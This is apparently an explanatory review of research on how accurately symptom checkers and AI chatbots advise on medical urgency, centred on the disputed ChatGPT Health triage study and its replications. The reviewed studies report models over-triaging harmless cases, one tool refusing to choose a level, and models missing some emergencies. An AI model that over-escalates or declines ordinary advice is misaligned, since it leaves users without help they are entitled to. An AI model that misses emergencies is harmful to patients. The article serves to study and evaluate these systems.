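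Symptom checkers' measured accuracy varies too widely for program quality to be the only cause. Accuracy for one of them, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% to 77.8% depending on the study. One reason is that studies divide urgency into different numbers of levels. The study with the lowest average accuracy, 25.9%, used six levels, while most used three or four and some used two. A slightly overcautious program will cross more boundaries on a six-level scale, and each crossing counts as an error.

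Another reason is that many programs answer only some of the cases. A symptom checker for adults can't assess a feverish toddler, and others don't cover certain complaints. In the 2020 test, the 22 programs gave 796 of a possible 990 pieces of advice on the 45 vignettes, and the researchers calculated accuracy from those 796 alone.

Suppose one symptom checker answers all 45 vignettes and gets 30 right (67%), while a second answers only 25 of the easier ones and gets 20 right (80%). If the first got 23 of those same 25 right, it is the better symptom checker despite its lower score.

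Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2023), in *How suitable are clinical vignettes for the evaluation of symptom checker apps?*, reanalysed two well-known sets of symptom checker results using test theory, the statistics exam boards use to check their questions. The programs tended to answer the easier cases, so their published accuracy usually overstated their ability. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty, most programs changed rank. Many vignettes were also poor test questions, and on some of them the programs that did well overall were more likely to be wrong.

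Results also depend on who enters the case, because a symptom checker asks questions that the vignette may not answer. In *Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024), two students entered the same 45 cases into the same 12 symptom checkers. For one student, about 53% of the programs' errors were too urgent, which is close to an even split between over-triage and under-triage. For the other, 74% were too urgent.

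### Textbook cases and real requests

That 2024 study was mainly meant to test whether textbook cases are misleading. Clinicians who write vignettes tend to include only the facts that matter. People deciding what to do about a symptom describe it less neatly, and most of them are not having one of fifteen textbook emergencies.

The researchers collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer medical questions. They drew posts at random and kept those in which someone described a new symptom and had not yet seen a doctor, stopping when they had 45 cases with the same mix of complaints that people enter into symptom checkers. They corrected typing errors and converted units but otherwise left the wording unchanged. In one case, a person had noticed a dent in their lower leg after sitting with their legs crossed for 20 minutes. Two physicians rated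 the cases separately and then agreed on an answer for each, classifying two as emergencies, 30 as non-emergencies and 13 as self-care.

Each cell below gives accuracy on Semigran's vignettes first and on the real requests second.

| | Laypeople | Symptom checkers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 60.9% → 62.4% | 48.9% → 67.8% | 57.8% → 67.6% |
| Emergency | 67.5% → 78.6% | 54.4% → 75.0% | 66.7% → 50.0% |
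| Non-emergency | 68.4% → 73.2% | 60.6% → 76.4% | 88.0% → 95.3% |
| Self-care | 46.7% → 34.6% | 31.7% → 46.8% | 18.7% → 6.2% |

The language models scored higher on real requests than on the textbook cases, almost entirely because the mix of cases was different. Two thirds of the real requests were non-emergencies, the level that the models chose most readily. If the models' accuracy at each level had stayed the same, the new mix alone would have raised their overall score from 58% to 67%. A program that told every user to see a doctor would also have scored 67% on the real requests, compared with 33% on the textbook cases. The 50% score for emergencies is very weak evidence because it comes from only five models and two cases.

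The symptom checkers' improvement is larger than the mix can explain, but the comparison isn't quite fair. On the real requests, a program got credit if either of two students got the right answer from it. For the textbook cases, the researchers reused the 2020 results, for which one person had entered everything, so each program had only one chance to be right. The programs may also have changed in the three years between the tests.

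Replacing the textbook cases also changed the programs' ranking, enough that a health service choosing the top performer would have picked a different one. After adjustment for difficulty, the symptom checker of England's NHS 111 service moved from eighth of the 12 to joint first, and Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh.

Later models still rarely recommend self-care. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice Using Prompts*, Kopka and Feufel gave ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, the same 45 cases ten times each. With a plain prompt to classify the case, the models were right on both emergencies every time, on 82.5% of non-emergencies and on only 13.4% of self-care cases. Their overall accuracy with that prompt was 63.3%, slightly worse than telling everyone to see a doctor. Across all the prompts tested, 88% of errors were recommendations for more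 urgent care than needed. The newest model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 52%, while the older o3 and GPT-5.1 Thinking both scored 70.7%.

How often the models recommend self-care depends partly on the wording of the prompt. In another version, the models were asked to consider whether the case resembled a typical one, what people usually do about such cases, and whether that would work here. Accuracy rose to 29.8% on self-care cases and hardly changed on the other levels. GPT-4.1 never recommended self-care with the plain prompt, but correctly did so in 43.8% of self-care cases with the new one. So the model could identify many of the harmless cases, but its advice with the plain prompt was more cautious than the physicians'.

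### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric cases

The real requests included only two emergencies, so those results provide almost no evidence about dangerous misses. Weilnhammer and colleagues provide much better evidence, at least for mental health. Their 112 psychiatric vignettes, rated by 50 clinicians, include 28 at each of four levels. The researchers tested 15 chatbots from eight companies, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

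A language model first turned each vignette into a message from the patient or, in about a quarter of cases, from someone else, such as a relative. The messages contained every fact needed to judge the urgency and had a median length of 564 words, far longer than most people would type. The chatbot received one message, with definitions of the four levels, and had to choose a level.

| Level | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
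|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care or existing appointment | 46.2% | 53.8% | not possible |
| Within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Emergency care now | 94.4% | not possible | 5.5% |

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5%. Of the 786 errors at all levels, 763 were over-triage and the other 23 were these missed emergencies, so no chatbot rated a case from the middle two levels as less urgent than its reference answer. (The two percentages in the bottom row do not quite add up to 100 because the researchers averaged accuracy across chatbots.)

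In all 23 misses, the chatbot's answer was one level too low. It recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours, which is a serious delay for someone in immediate danger but much better than a routine appointment. The chatbots often described severe deterioration, or a person no longer able to keep themselves safe, and then justified waiting because the person was not actively suicidal or violent. This error could matter for people with psychosis or self-neglect, who can be in danger without being suicidal or violent.

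The 5.5% figure is less certain than it would be if all 415 trials were independent, because they repeat the same 28 emergencies and 15 chatbots. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 15.9%.

"Within a week" was by far the hardest level for the chatbots. Four got none of the 28 vignettes right, and nine did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Clinicians also had trouble agreeing on this level, so the reference answers may have been at fault. To check, the researchers scored the chatbots against the clinicians' ratings. Over-triage still dominated, and accuracy was still lowest at "within a week" among the vignettes on which clinicians clearly agreed. This is reassuring, but clinicians clearly agreed on only six vignettes at that level.

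The chatbots looked somewhat less safe by the clinicians' standard. They under-triaged in 35 of 430 trials (8.1%) on vignettes that at least three quarters of the clinicians had rated as emergencies. At least 12 of those 35 trials must have involved vignettes that the researchers had written as less urgent, because the chatbots under-triaged in only 23 trials on the vignettes written as emergencies.

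Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more, which suggests that they differ mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. Newer models were not consistently better. Overall accuracy rose by 25 percentage points between two versions of Gemini Pro but fell by about five between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Changes in emergency detection were small, with some increases and some decreases.

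The chatbots' stated confidence did not help to identify errors either. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Zhu and colleagues had more encouraging results with two later models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which triaged simulated patients based on emergency department records. Both models reported lower confidence when they placed a patient from the top two hospital triage levels in the bottom two. Not every model in the study did this, so users can't rely on it.

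### When chatbots answer in their own words

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same cases in two formats to see how much the format matters. In the first, the model had to choose one of four levels of urgency, which were home monitoring, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or the emergency department now. Few users ask a chatbot to choose from such a list, so in the second format the model replied freely, and another language model judged which level the reply conveyed.

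The cases came from five existing collections, including HealthBench, Semigran's vignettes, the ChatGPT Health vignettes and posts from r/AskDocs. When the original labels did not fit the four levels, five emergency physicians rated each case independently. The figures below cover the 527 cases with a single agreed level, and the last row is the average of all 12 models.

| Model | Picking a level: too urgent | Picking a level: not urgent enough | Free reply: too urgent | Free reply: not urgent enough |
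|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |
| Average | 17.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 23.8% |

Average accuracy was about 71% in both formats, but the direction of the errors reversed. Every model over-triaged less and under-triaged more when it replied freely. When the two formats gave different urgency levels for the same case, the free reply was less urgent 91% of the time.

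Half of the 527 cases are emergencies, so more cases could be under-triaged than over-triaged. The reversal between the two formats remains after allowing for this. When picking a level, the models over-triaged about 36% of the cases where over-triage was possible and under-triaged about 13% of those where under-triage was possible. In free replies, they over-triaged about 9% and under-triaged about 28%.

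Linzmayer and colleagues report that inadequate free replies to emergencies often opened with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor or going to an urgent care clinic, and only later listed the signs that should send the user to an emergency department. The reply to the dizzy user in CARE-BENCH had a similar structure. That order works well for a minor complaint, which is why free replies were more accurate on the two less urgent levels.

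How to score such a reply is debatable. When two of the researchers independently judged the urgency of 132 replies, they agreed on 73.3% of them. The judging model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than they agreed with each other, so it was no worse than a person. But because the researchers disagreed on about a quarter of the replies, some of the measured under-triage may come from replies that contained the right advice in the wrong place, where a frightened user might still find it.

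A similar check in the psychiatric study had a different result. Weilnhammer and colleagues removed the level definitions and asked the chatbots for a one-sentence recommendation that included when to seek any medical assessment. The chatbots over-triaged 39.6% of cases, under-triaged only 1.4%, and recognised 96.2% of emergencies. The subject matter may explain part of the difference, since developers have had strong reasons to make chatbots careful about suicide. The length of the reply seems at least as important, because a chatbot that must say when to seek assessment in a single sentence can't begin with mild advice and put the emergency warning further down.

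AcuityBench also shows that the old textbook cases remain difficult. When models picked a level for Semigran's vignettes, their average accuracy was only 59.6%, the lowest of the three vignette collections, even though the vignettes have been public since 2015 and may well be in the models' training data. Of the 45 vignettes, 34 have a single agreed level, and 15 of those are self-care cases, which many models over-triage. The other 11 are either on the border between two levels or cases on which the physicians disagreed, although earlier studies accepted only one answer for each.

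### Which error dominates

When language models must choose a triage level, their errors are mostly over-triage, mainly when a person needs only self-care or a non-urgent appointment. In CARE-BENCH, Hua and colleagues found that 11 models over-triaged 29.4% of patients' own questions and under-triaged 11.3%. Symptom checkers vary widely, with some sending nearly everyone to a doctor and others missing half of all emergencies. Under-triage is the larger problem in AcuityBench's free-form replies, the test closest to ordinary chatbot use.

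There are still few results for the latest models. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* ranks 20 models on 900 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but four others, including GPT-6 Astra, scored too close to it to separate. The weakest model did worse than escalating every patient would have. The single overall score does not show whether the best models still tend to over-triage.

Over-triage is even more common among real users because far more of them need self-care than emergency care. If 1,000 people had the same needs as those in the r/AskDocs sample, about 289 would need only self-care and 44 would need emergency care. At the ChatGPT models' accuracy with the plain prompt, 250 of the 289 would receive advice that was too urgent. At the psychiatric study's miss rate, two or three of the 44 would be told they could wait. Even if the miss rate were five times as high, the models would miss only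 about 12 emergencies. These numbers are rough because the sample contained just two emergencies, and people with symptoms such as crushing chest pain seldom post on Reddit. But for any similar mix of users, over-triage will be more common than under-triage, even if a chatbot misses a dangerous share of emergencies.

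## The ChatGPT Health test and what changed when it was repeated

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* announced a section of ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and health apps. Two days later, a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York began testing it. News reports of the results focused on the finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. In the psychiatric test, 15 chatbots under-triaged only 5.5%. In both tests, the chatbots had to choose one of four urgency levels, so the answer format alone can't explain such a large gap. Most of the gap comes from a single scenario, the 36-year-old with asthma.

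### How the test worked

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 30 scenarios in 21 areas of medicine. The team wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added objective data (vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results). Half of the 60 vignettes were clear cases and half were edge cases. The four possible answers were to monitor at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

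The team then made 16 variants of each vignette, one for every combination of four details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. The message did or didn't mention a barrier to care, such as having no insurance or transport, and did or didn't include a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms. The 60 vignettes produced 960 messages, and five team members entered each one in a new conversation on the ChatGPT website. According to the study log, the underlying model was GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5.

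Each message was in the first person but laid out like a form, with headings for symptoms, history and test results. ChatGPT Health was told to use only the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, pick one letter from A to D, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question. The symptom-only messages also asked what "these results might mean", although they contained no results.

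None of the four lettered answers was to see a doctor the same day, so a chatbot that would otherwise have advised this had to choose between an answer that allowed a two-day wait and one that sent the person to hospital at once.

Race, gender and barriers to care made no statistically significant difference to the advice, but the data on race were too sparse to rule out a large effect. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to seven and a half times those for white patients. Remarks from family or friends changed some of the advice, but only in edge cases.

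### Results at each level

These are the results for the clear cases:

| Reference answer | Scenarios | Replies | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | not possible |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | not possible | 51.6% |

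Accuracy was high at the middle urgency levels and low at both ends, a pattern Ramaswamy's team calls an inverted U. They suggest that ChatGPT Health's training data may contain too few very mild and very serious cases. But each level had only two to five scenarios, so one or two unusual ones could produce the same shape.

Over-triage of home-care patients varied a lot between the four scenarios. ChatGPT Health's advice was too urgent in 13 of 32 replies about a sore throat and in 31 of 32 about a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding. Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* describes a reply that told someone with a three-day sore throat to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which seems excessive. Rectal bleeding in a young adult usually comes from haemorrhoids, but many doctors would probably still want to hear about it.

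The 64.8% over-triage rate is also an average of two very different rates. ChatGPT Health over-triaged home-care patients in 34.4% of replies when it had objective data and in 95.3% (61 of 64) when it did not. Few people with a sore throat have laboratory results, so the higher figure is more relevant to ordinary users.

In 35 of 160 replies about patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department, the only way to over-triage at that level. These results contradict Healthcare Brew's (2026) report that it sent no one without an emergency to the emergency room. Of the 35 replies, 22 concerned a patient with sudden weakness on one side of the face. The reference diagnosis was Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of the facial nerve, but a drooping face is also a well-known sign of stroke, so the caution is easy to understand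 even though the study counts it as over-triage.

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared after the team adjusted for vignette difficulty.

### Two scenarios behind the 51.6%

The emergency department was the sole correct answer in only two of the original 30 scenarios: the asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team tested four more with classic symptoms. The table shows how many replies under-triaged each one.

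| Emergency | With objective data | Symptoms and history only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Severe allergic reaction | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Aortic dissection | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |

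The headline rate, 33 of 64, comes from the first two rows. In all 33 replies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Some news reports made this sound worse. dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature* stated that the chatbot told these patients to stay at home or book a routine appointment, which it never did.

The explanations for these answers are the most worrying part of the study. In one asthma reply, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but added that the "findings don't prove immediate respiratory failure". Several others treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The patient with ketoacidosis was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes who was thirsty and slightly nauseated, with high blood sugar, ketones in the blood and a slightly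 acidic pH. One reply correctly identified "early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still advised waiting for a doctor. Ramaswamy's team objects that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency, because it can quickly get worse.

The researchers conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies with classic symptoms but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, similarly said in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that the chatbot had trouble with cases involving an "element of time". That may be right, but the evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one asthma attack. Ketoacidosis also develops over time, and ChatGPT Health sent that patient to the emergency department in 27 of 32 replies.

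### Missing crisis banners

The team also checked whether ChatGPT displayed a banner for the 988 suicide and crisis line when a message described suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in all 16 variants of one vignette, but in none when the same vignette included normal laboratory results. The team then tested five more scenarios, for a total of seven scenarios and 14 vignettes. The banner never appeared for ten of the vignettes.

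In Mount Sinai's announcement, Nadkarni describes the banner as "inverted relative to clinical risk", appearing more reliably when the danger was lower. The counts do little to support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) when the patient had thought of a method, and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not. All 16 came from one vignette, and 23 of the 25 came from one scenario. The banner was clearly unreliable, but seven scenarios are too few to show that it tended to appear more often in less dangerous cases.

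### The reviewers' objections

The journal published its reviewers' comments on *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* along with the team's replies. One reviewer pointed out that only four of the clear vignettes were emergencies, too few for a paper whose main claim was about emergencies. The team accepted that this made the under-triage rate imprecise but argued that the failures "are not ambiguous and carry real potential for patient harm". They also added the four classic emergencies. The reviewer then observed that ChatGPT Health did better across all six emergencies than the paper had first suggested. The combined under-triage rate would be 33 of 192, or 17.2%. The team acknowledged that asthma accounted for most of the misses but kept 51.6% as the main figure.

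The same reviewer objected that the 960 replies were not separate tests, and the team agreed. The variants mostly left the advice unchanged, so the evidence for the emergency result is closer to four observations than to 64.

Two reviewers doubted that real users write such orderly messages. One suggested letting ChatGPT Health answer freely and then assigning an urgency level to the reply. Ramaswamy's team replied that they needed uniform messages to isolate the effect of race, gender and the other changes, and that requiring the model to answer with a letter made the scoring reproducible. They had not tried any other wording. Their reasoning supports comparisons between variants well, since every variant had the same format. It is much weaker support for the 51.6% figure, which readers will take as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

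Another objection was that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to open ChatGPT. The team answered that the tool is available at all hours and doesn't turn such users away, and that OpenAI's HealthBench includes emergency referrals. They added that even rare failures can cause harm when many people use a product. These points justify testing emergencies but don't help estimate how many users are at risk.

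The team also argued that their error rates were probably a lower limit, because real users give less complete information than the vignettes did. Their emergency results don't fit this well. ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 56.2% of replies when it had objective data and 46.9% when it didn't, although the difference could be due to chance. It never missed the ketoacidosis patient who gave only symptoms. Real users may leave out something vital, but ChatGPT can ask for it in an ordinary conversation.

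During the review, the team dropped the original title, which began "The jagged edge of ChatGPT Health", for the current neutral one.

### Six other models in four formats

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the experiment the reviewer had suggested. They gave the same 60 vignettes to six other models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't include ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where they work. They used only one of the 16 variants, in which the patient was a white man with no barrier to care and no remark from family or friends.

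The four formats varied the wording of the case and the kind of answer. For the patient wording, the researchers used a language model to rewrite each vignette as an ordinary message without adding or removing facts. A physician compared all 60 rewrites with the originals and found eight that had changed the content or apparent urgency, which the researchers replaced. When a model replied freely, two other language models judged which of the four levels it had recommended.

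| Wording of the case | Answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Emergency under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient wording | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient wording | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Emergency under-triage tripled between formats, but accuracy over all 60 vignettes changed by less than six percentage points because only four of them count as clear emergencies. The original 51.6% figure came from the same four vignettes.

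The errors were spread unevenly across those four vignettes. This table shows how often the models chose the emergency department, out of 12 runs each. Where the two judges disagreed about the free replies, it gives both counts.

| Vignette | Original prompt | Patient wording, free text | Patient wording, letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with laboratory results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 or 6 | 12 |
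| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 or 8 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |

When the models had to pick a letter, they missed only the asthma patient who gave no measurements. In free text, they also appeared to miss many of the patients with ketoacidosis symptoms and some of the asthma patients with measurements.

### What the free replies advised

Every free-text miss received the label "24 to 48 hours", but the advice was more urgent than that. For the patient with ketoacidosis symptoms, the models named the condition and advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing someone the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. For the asthma patient without measurements, they advised care within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

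The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any advice about what to do if things changed. They rated "get seen today" one level below "go to the emergency department now". That lower level also covers an appointment the day after tomorrow, so telling the patient to wait until then would have received the same score. But someone with type 1 diabetes probably owns a blood sugar meter, and could be in hospital within the hour if they followed the model's actual advice.

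Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate that 60% of all free replies made emergency care depend on something the model didn't know, such as a blood sugar reading, and that 37% asked the patient a direct question. These percentages are approximate because they come from keyword searches. In practice, the patient would answer and the advice might change, but the experiment ended after one reply.

AcuityBench also found that free-text replies tended to look less urgent than a chosen level. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier found the opposite with an asthma case they wrote themselves, which they gave to five models 25 times in each format. In free text, all five recommended emergency care every time. When they had to choose a letter, the two Claude models still did so every time, but GPT-5.2 did so only four times, Gemini 3 Flash six times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. An early version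 of the paper concluded that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but the researchers withdrew that as a general claim after the results on the 60 original vignettes.

A further trial suggests that instructions also matter. The researchers told the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% on the patient-worded vignettes, the highest score in the study, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 66.7%. Each model answered each vignette once, so smaller differences in this trial mean little.

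### Changed advice or changed scoring

The experiment can't establish whether the models gave the same good advice in every format and the scoring made it look worse, because each format produced a new reply. Suppose a model writes "see someone today" in free text and picks "emergency department now" when it has to choose a letter. Both replies may reflect the same level of urgency, and the judges may have lost some of it when they converted the text into a level. Or the model may give milder advice when it writes freely. Either explanation would produce the 50% and the 21%.

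The original prompt also asked for an explanation before the letter, while the patient-worded version allowed only the letter. Two judges had to interpret the free replies, and they disagreed on 11.5% of them, whereas the letters needed no interpretation. A better test would score the same piece of advice in two ways. For instance, each model could assign an urgency level to a reply it had already written, and clinicians who couldn't see that level could assign their own.

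Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this limit. In the title of their early version, they blamed the evaluation format, "not model capability", but the current title reads "not only model capability". The titles of both the original study and the repeat became more cautious as the evidence came in.

### The disputed asthma label

Some of the disagreement concerned the reference answers. To check the judges, a physician on Fraile Navarro and colleagues' team assessed 24 of the models' replies without knowing what urgency level the judges had assigned. The researchers then reviewed 15 replies on which the physician had disagreed with both judges or with the reference answer. On all 15, the physician and at least one judge interpreted the model's advice the same way, but the physician's own choice of urgency matched the reference answer on only six. This is one physician's opinion, and the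 sample deliberately included many difficult replies, so the result can't be read as a general rate.

That physician did not accept that the emergency department was the only correct answer for the asthma patient. The case for the label is much stronger when the message includes measurements. The patient has low oxygen, a reduced peak flow and slightly raised carbon dioxide. Someone breathing fast would normally have low carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough. The original researchers cite this combination as a sign of approaching respiratory failure.

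The symptom-only version removes all of those measurements but keeps the label. It describes a person who is still wheezing after using an inhaler but can speak in full sentences. Most clinicians would surely want this person examined soon. It is debatable whether that has to happen in an emergency department, and the auditing physician judged a reply recommending same-day care to be appropriate and safe.

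ChatGPT Health's result depends heavily on the choice of label. The next table shows its emergency under-triage rate recalculated without the asthma vignettes whose label is disputed, first for the original two scenarios and then with the four classic emergencies added.

| Asthma vignettes counted as emergencies | Original two scenarios | All six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the study | 33 of 64 (51.6%) | 33 of 192 (17.2%) |
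| Only the one with measurements | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 18 of 176 (10.2%) |
| Neither | 5 of 32 (15.6%) | 5 of 160 (3.1%) |

The middle row seems the most defensible, since the measurements make the asthma attack a clear emergency. But no column gives the true rate, because that depends on the emergencies people actually bring to ChatGPT Health, and six scenarios that researchers picked can't represent them. The team also tested the classic emergencies more than two weeks after the others, and OpenAI may have updated the model in between.

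### Looking inside smaller models

The answer format may change a model's triage because an instruction to pick a letter alters how the model interprets the case. Or the model may interpret the case the same way but have trouble turning that interpretation into a letter. To distinguish between these explanations, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, examined the internals of three small, publicly downloadable models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

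The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into features that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. The features they had identified as medical were active while the model processed the patient's story, whichever kind of answer it had to give. When the model chose a letter, none of these features was active, and most of the measured influence on the choice came from features that responded to the answer instructions.

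The researchers then trained simple classifiers to tell from the models' internal activity whether the emergency department was an accepted answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored at least 0.95 while the models processed the story. When the models chose a letter, the score fell to 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 in the larger one and 0.53 in Qwen. All three models therefore contained information about urgency, but it was harder to find when they answered.

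Part of this result was inevitable because these models process text from left to right. The instruction to pick a letter came after the story, so it could not have affected how they processed the story. The classifiers also show only that the information was present, not that the models used it. When the researchers directly altered features linked to the answer format, at most two of 60 answers changed. It is plausible that the models detect urgency and then fail to use it when choosing a letter, but nobody has yet shown that this causes the errors.

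The format effect also varied in size and direction here. Free text raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% and lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. The smaller model had mostly been choosing "within weeks" for patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, so the order of the options caused nearly all of its apparent weakness at triage.

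### Was ChatGPT Health worse than other systems?

Format effects can't explain differences between systems that received the same prompt. With the original prompt, the six models under-triaged in 16.7% of their replies to emergencies, compared with 51.6% for ChatGPT Health. But the 16.7% covers only four emergency messages, one variant of each vignette. ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of those four (25%).

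That comparison unfairly favors ChatGPT Health. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department for only one of the 16 variants of the symptom-only asthma vignette, and that was the variant Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. Other models might also have done worse on the remaining variants. When the researchers ran all 16 variants of both symptom-only emergencies, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only seven of the asthma variants and nine of the ketoacidosis ones.

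The contrast is clearest on the asthma vignette with measurements, which has the better-supported label. With the same prompt, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health did so for only three of 16 variants. Its smaller underlying model may partly explain the less cautious advice.

Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) made a fuller comparison in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, using all 960 prompts. OpenEvidence is an AI tool for physicians that retrieves medical sources before it answers. Two of the researchers had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study.

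| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies under-triaged | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| With objective data | 56.2% | 0% |
| Symptoms and history only | 46.9% | 25% |
| Home-care patients over-triaged | 64.8% | 68.0% |
| With objective data | 34.4% | 57.8% |
| Symptoms and history only | 95.3% | 78.7% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies than ChatGPT Health and over-triaged home-care patients only slightly more often overall, so it wasn't simply recommending more urgent care to everyone. Objective data helped OpenEvidence recognise emergencies but didn't help ChatGPT Health. The emergency figures come from the same two scenarios, so they can't show that OpenEvidence is safer in general.

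OpenEvidence also refused to choose a level in 65 of its 960 replies and asked for more evidence. All 65 were replies to symptom-only messages about patients who needed home care or a routine appointment, and Jia and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. A physician can easily supply a missing test result, but a person at home usually can't and might take a refusal as a reason to worry or as permission to wait.

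### OpenAI's response

OpenAI objected mainly to the format. A spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Word & Brown, the company said that people are supposed to give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions, and that it was still improving the model's safety before a wider release. The replication partly supports the point about follow-up questions, since many free replies asked questions or depended on further information. But it tested other models and never let the patient answer, so it can't show that ChatGPT Health would have sent the asthma patient to hospital after a longer conversation.

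The early test's results probably applied to fewer people than its coverage implied. Mount Sinai said that about 40 million people a day used ChatGPT Health, but that was OpenAI's figure for everyone who asked ChatGPT about healthcare. ChatGPT Health was open to only a limited number of users at the time.

In June, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context, the two abilities most at issue in the dispute (*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, 2026). It opened the health section to users across the US on July 23 (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). The 51.6% figure comes from the version available to a few people in January, so it is a poor guide to the advice that many more people receive now. Ramaswamy's team plans to test later versions, and the 960 original messages are public, so anyone with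 access to the current version could repeat the test.

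## Recognising an emergency and deciding when to send someone to hospital

Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain to see a doctor tomorrow, and he turns out to be having a heart attack. The chatbot may have badly underestimated the chance of a heart attack. Or its estimate may have been reasonable, say 4%, but below its threshold for sending someone to hospital. Better medical knowledge would correct only the first error.

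*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) advises doctors to withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat without further tests when it is above a higher one, and test when it is in between. The thresholds depend on the benefits and risks of the treatment and the test. Sending someone to hospital also has benefits and risks, so there is likewise a probability of disease above which sending them is the better choice.

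### How likely is likely enough

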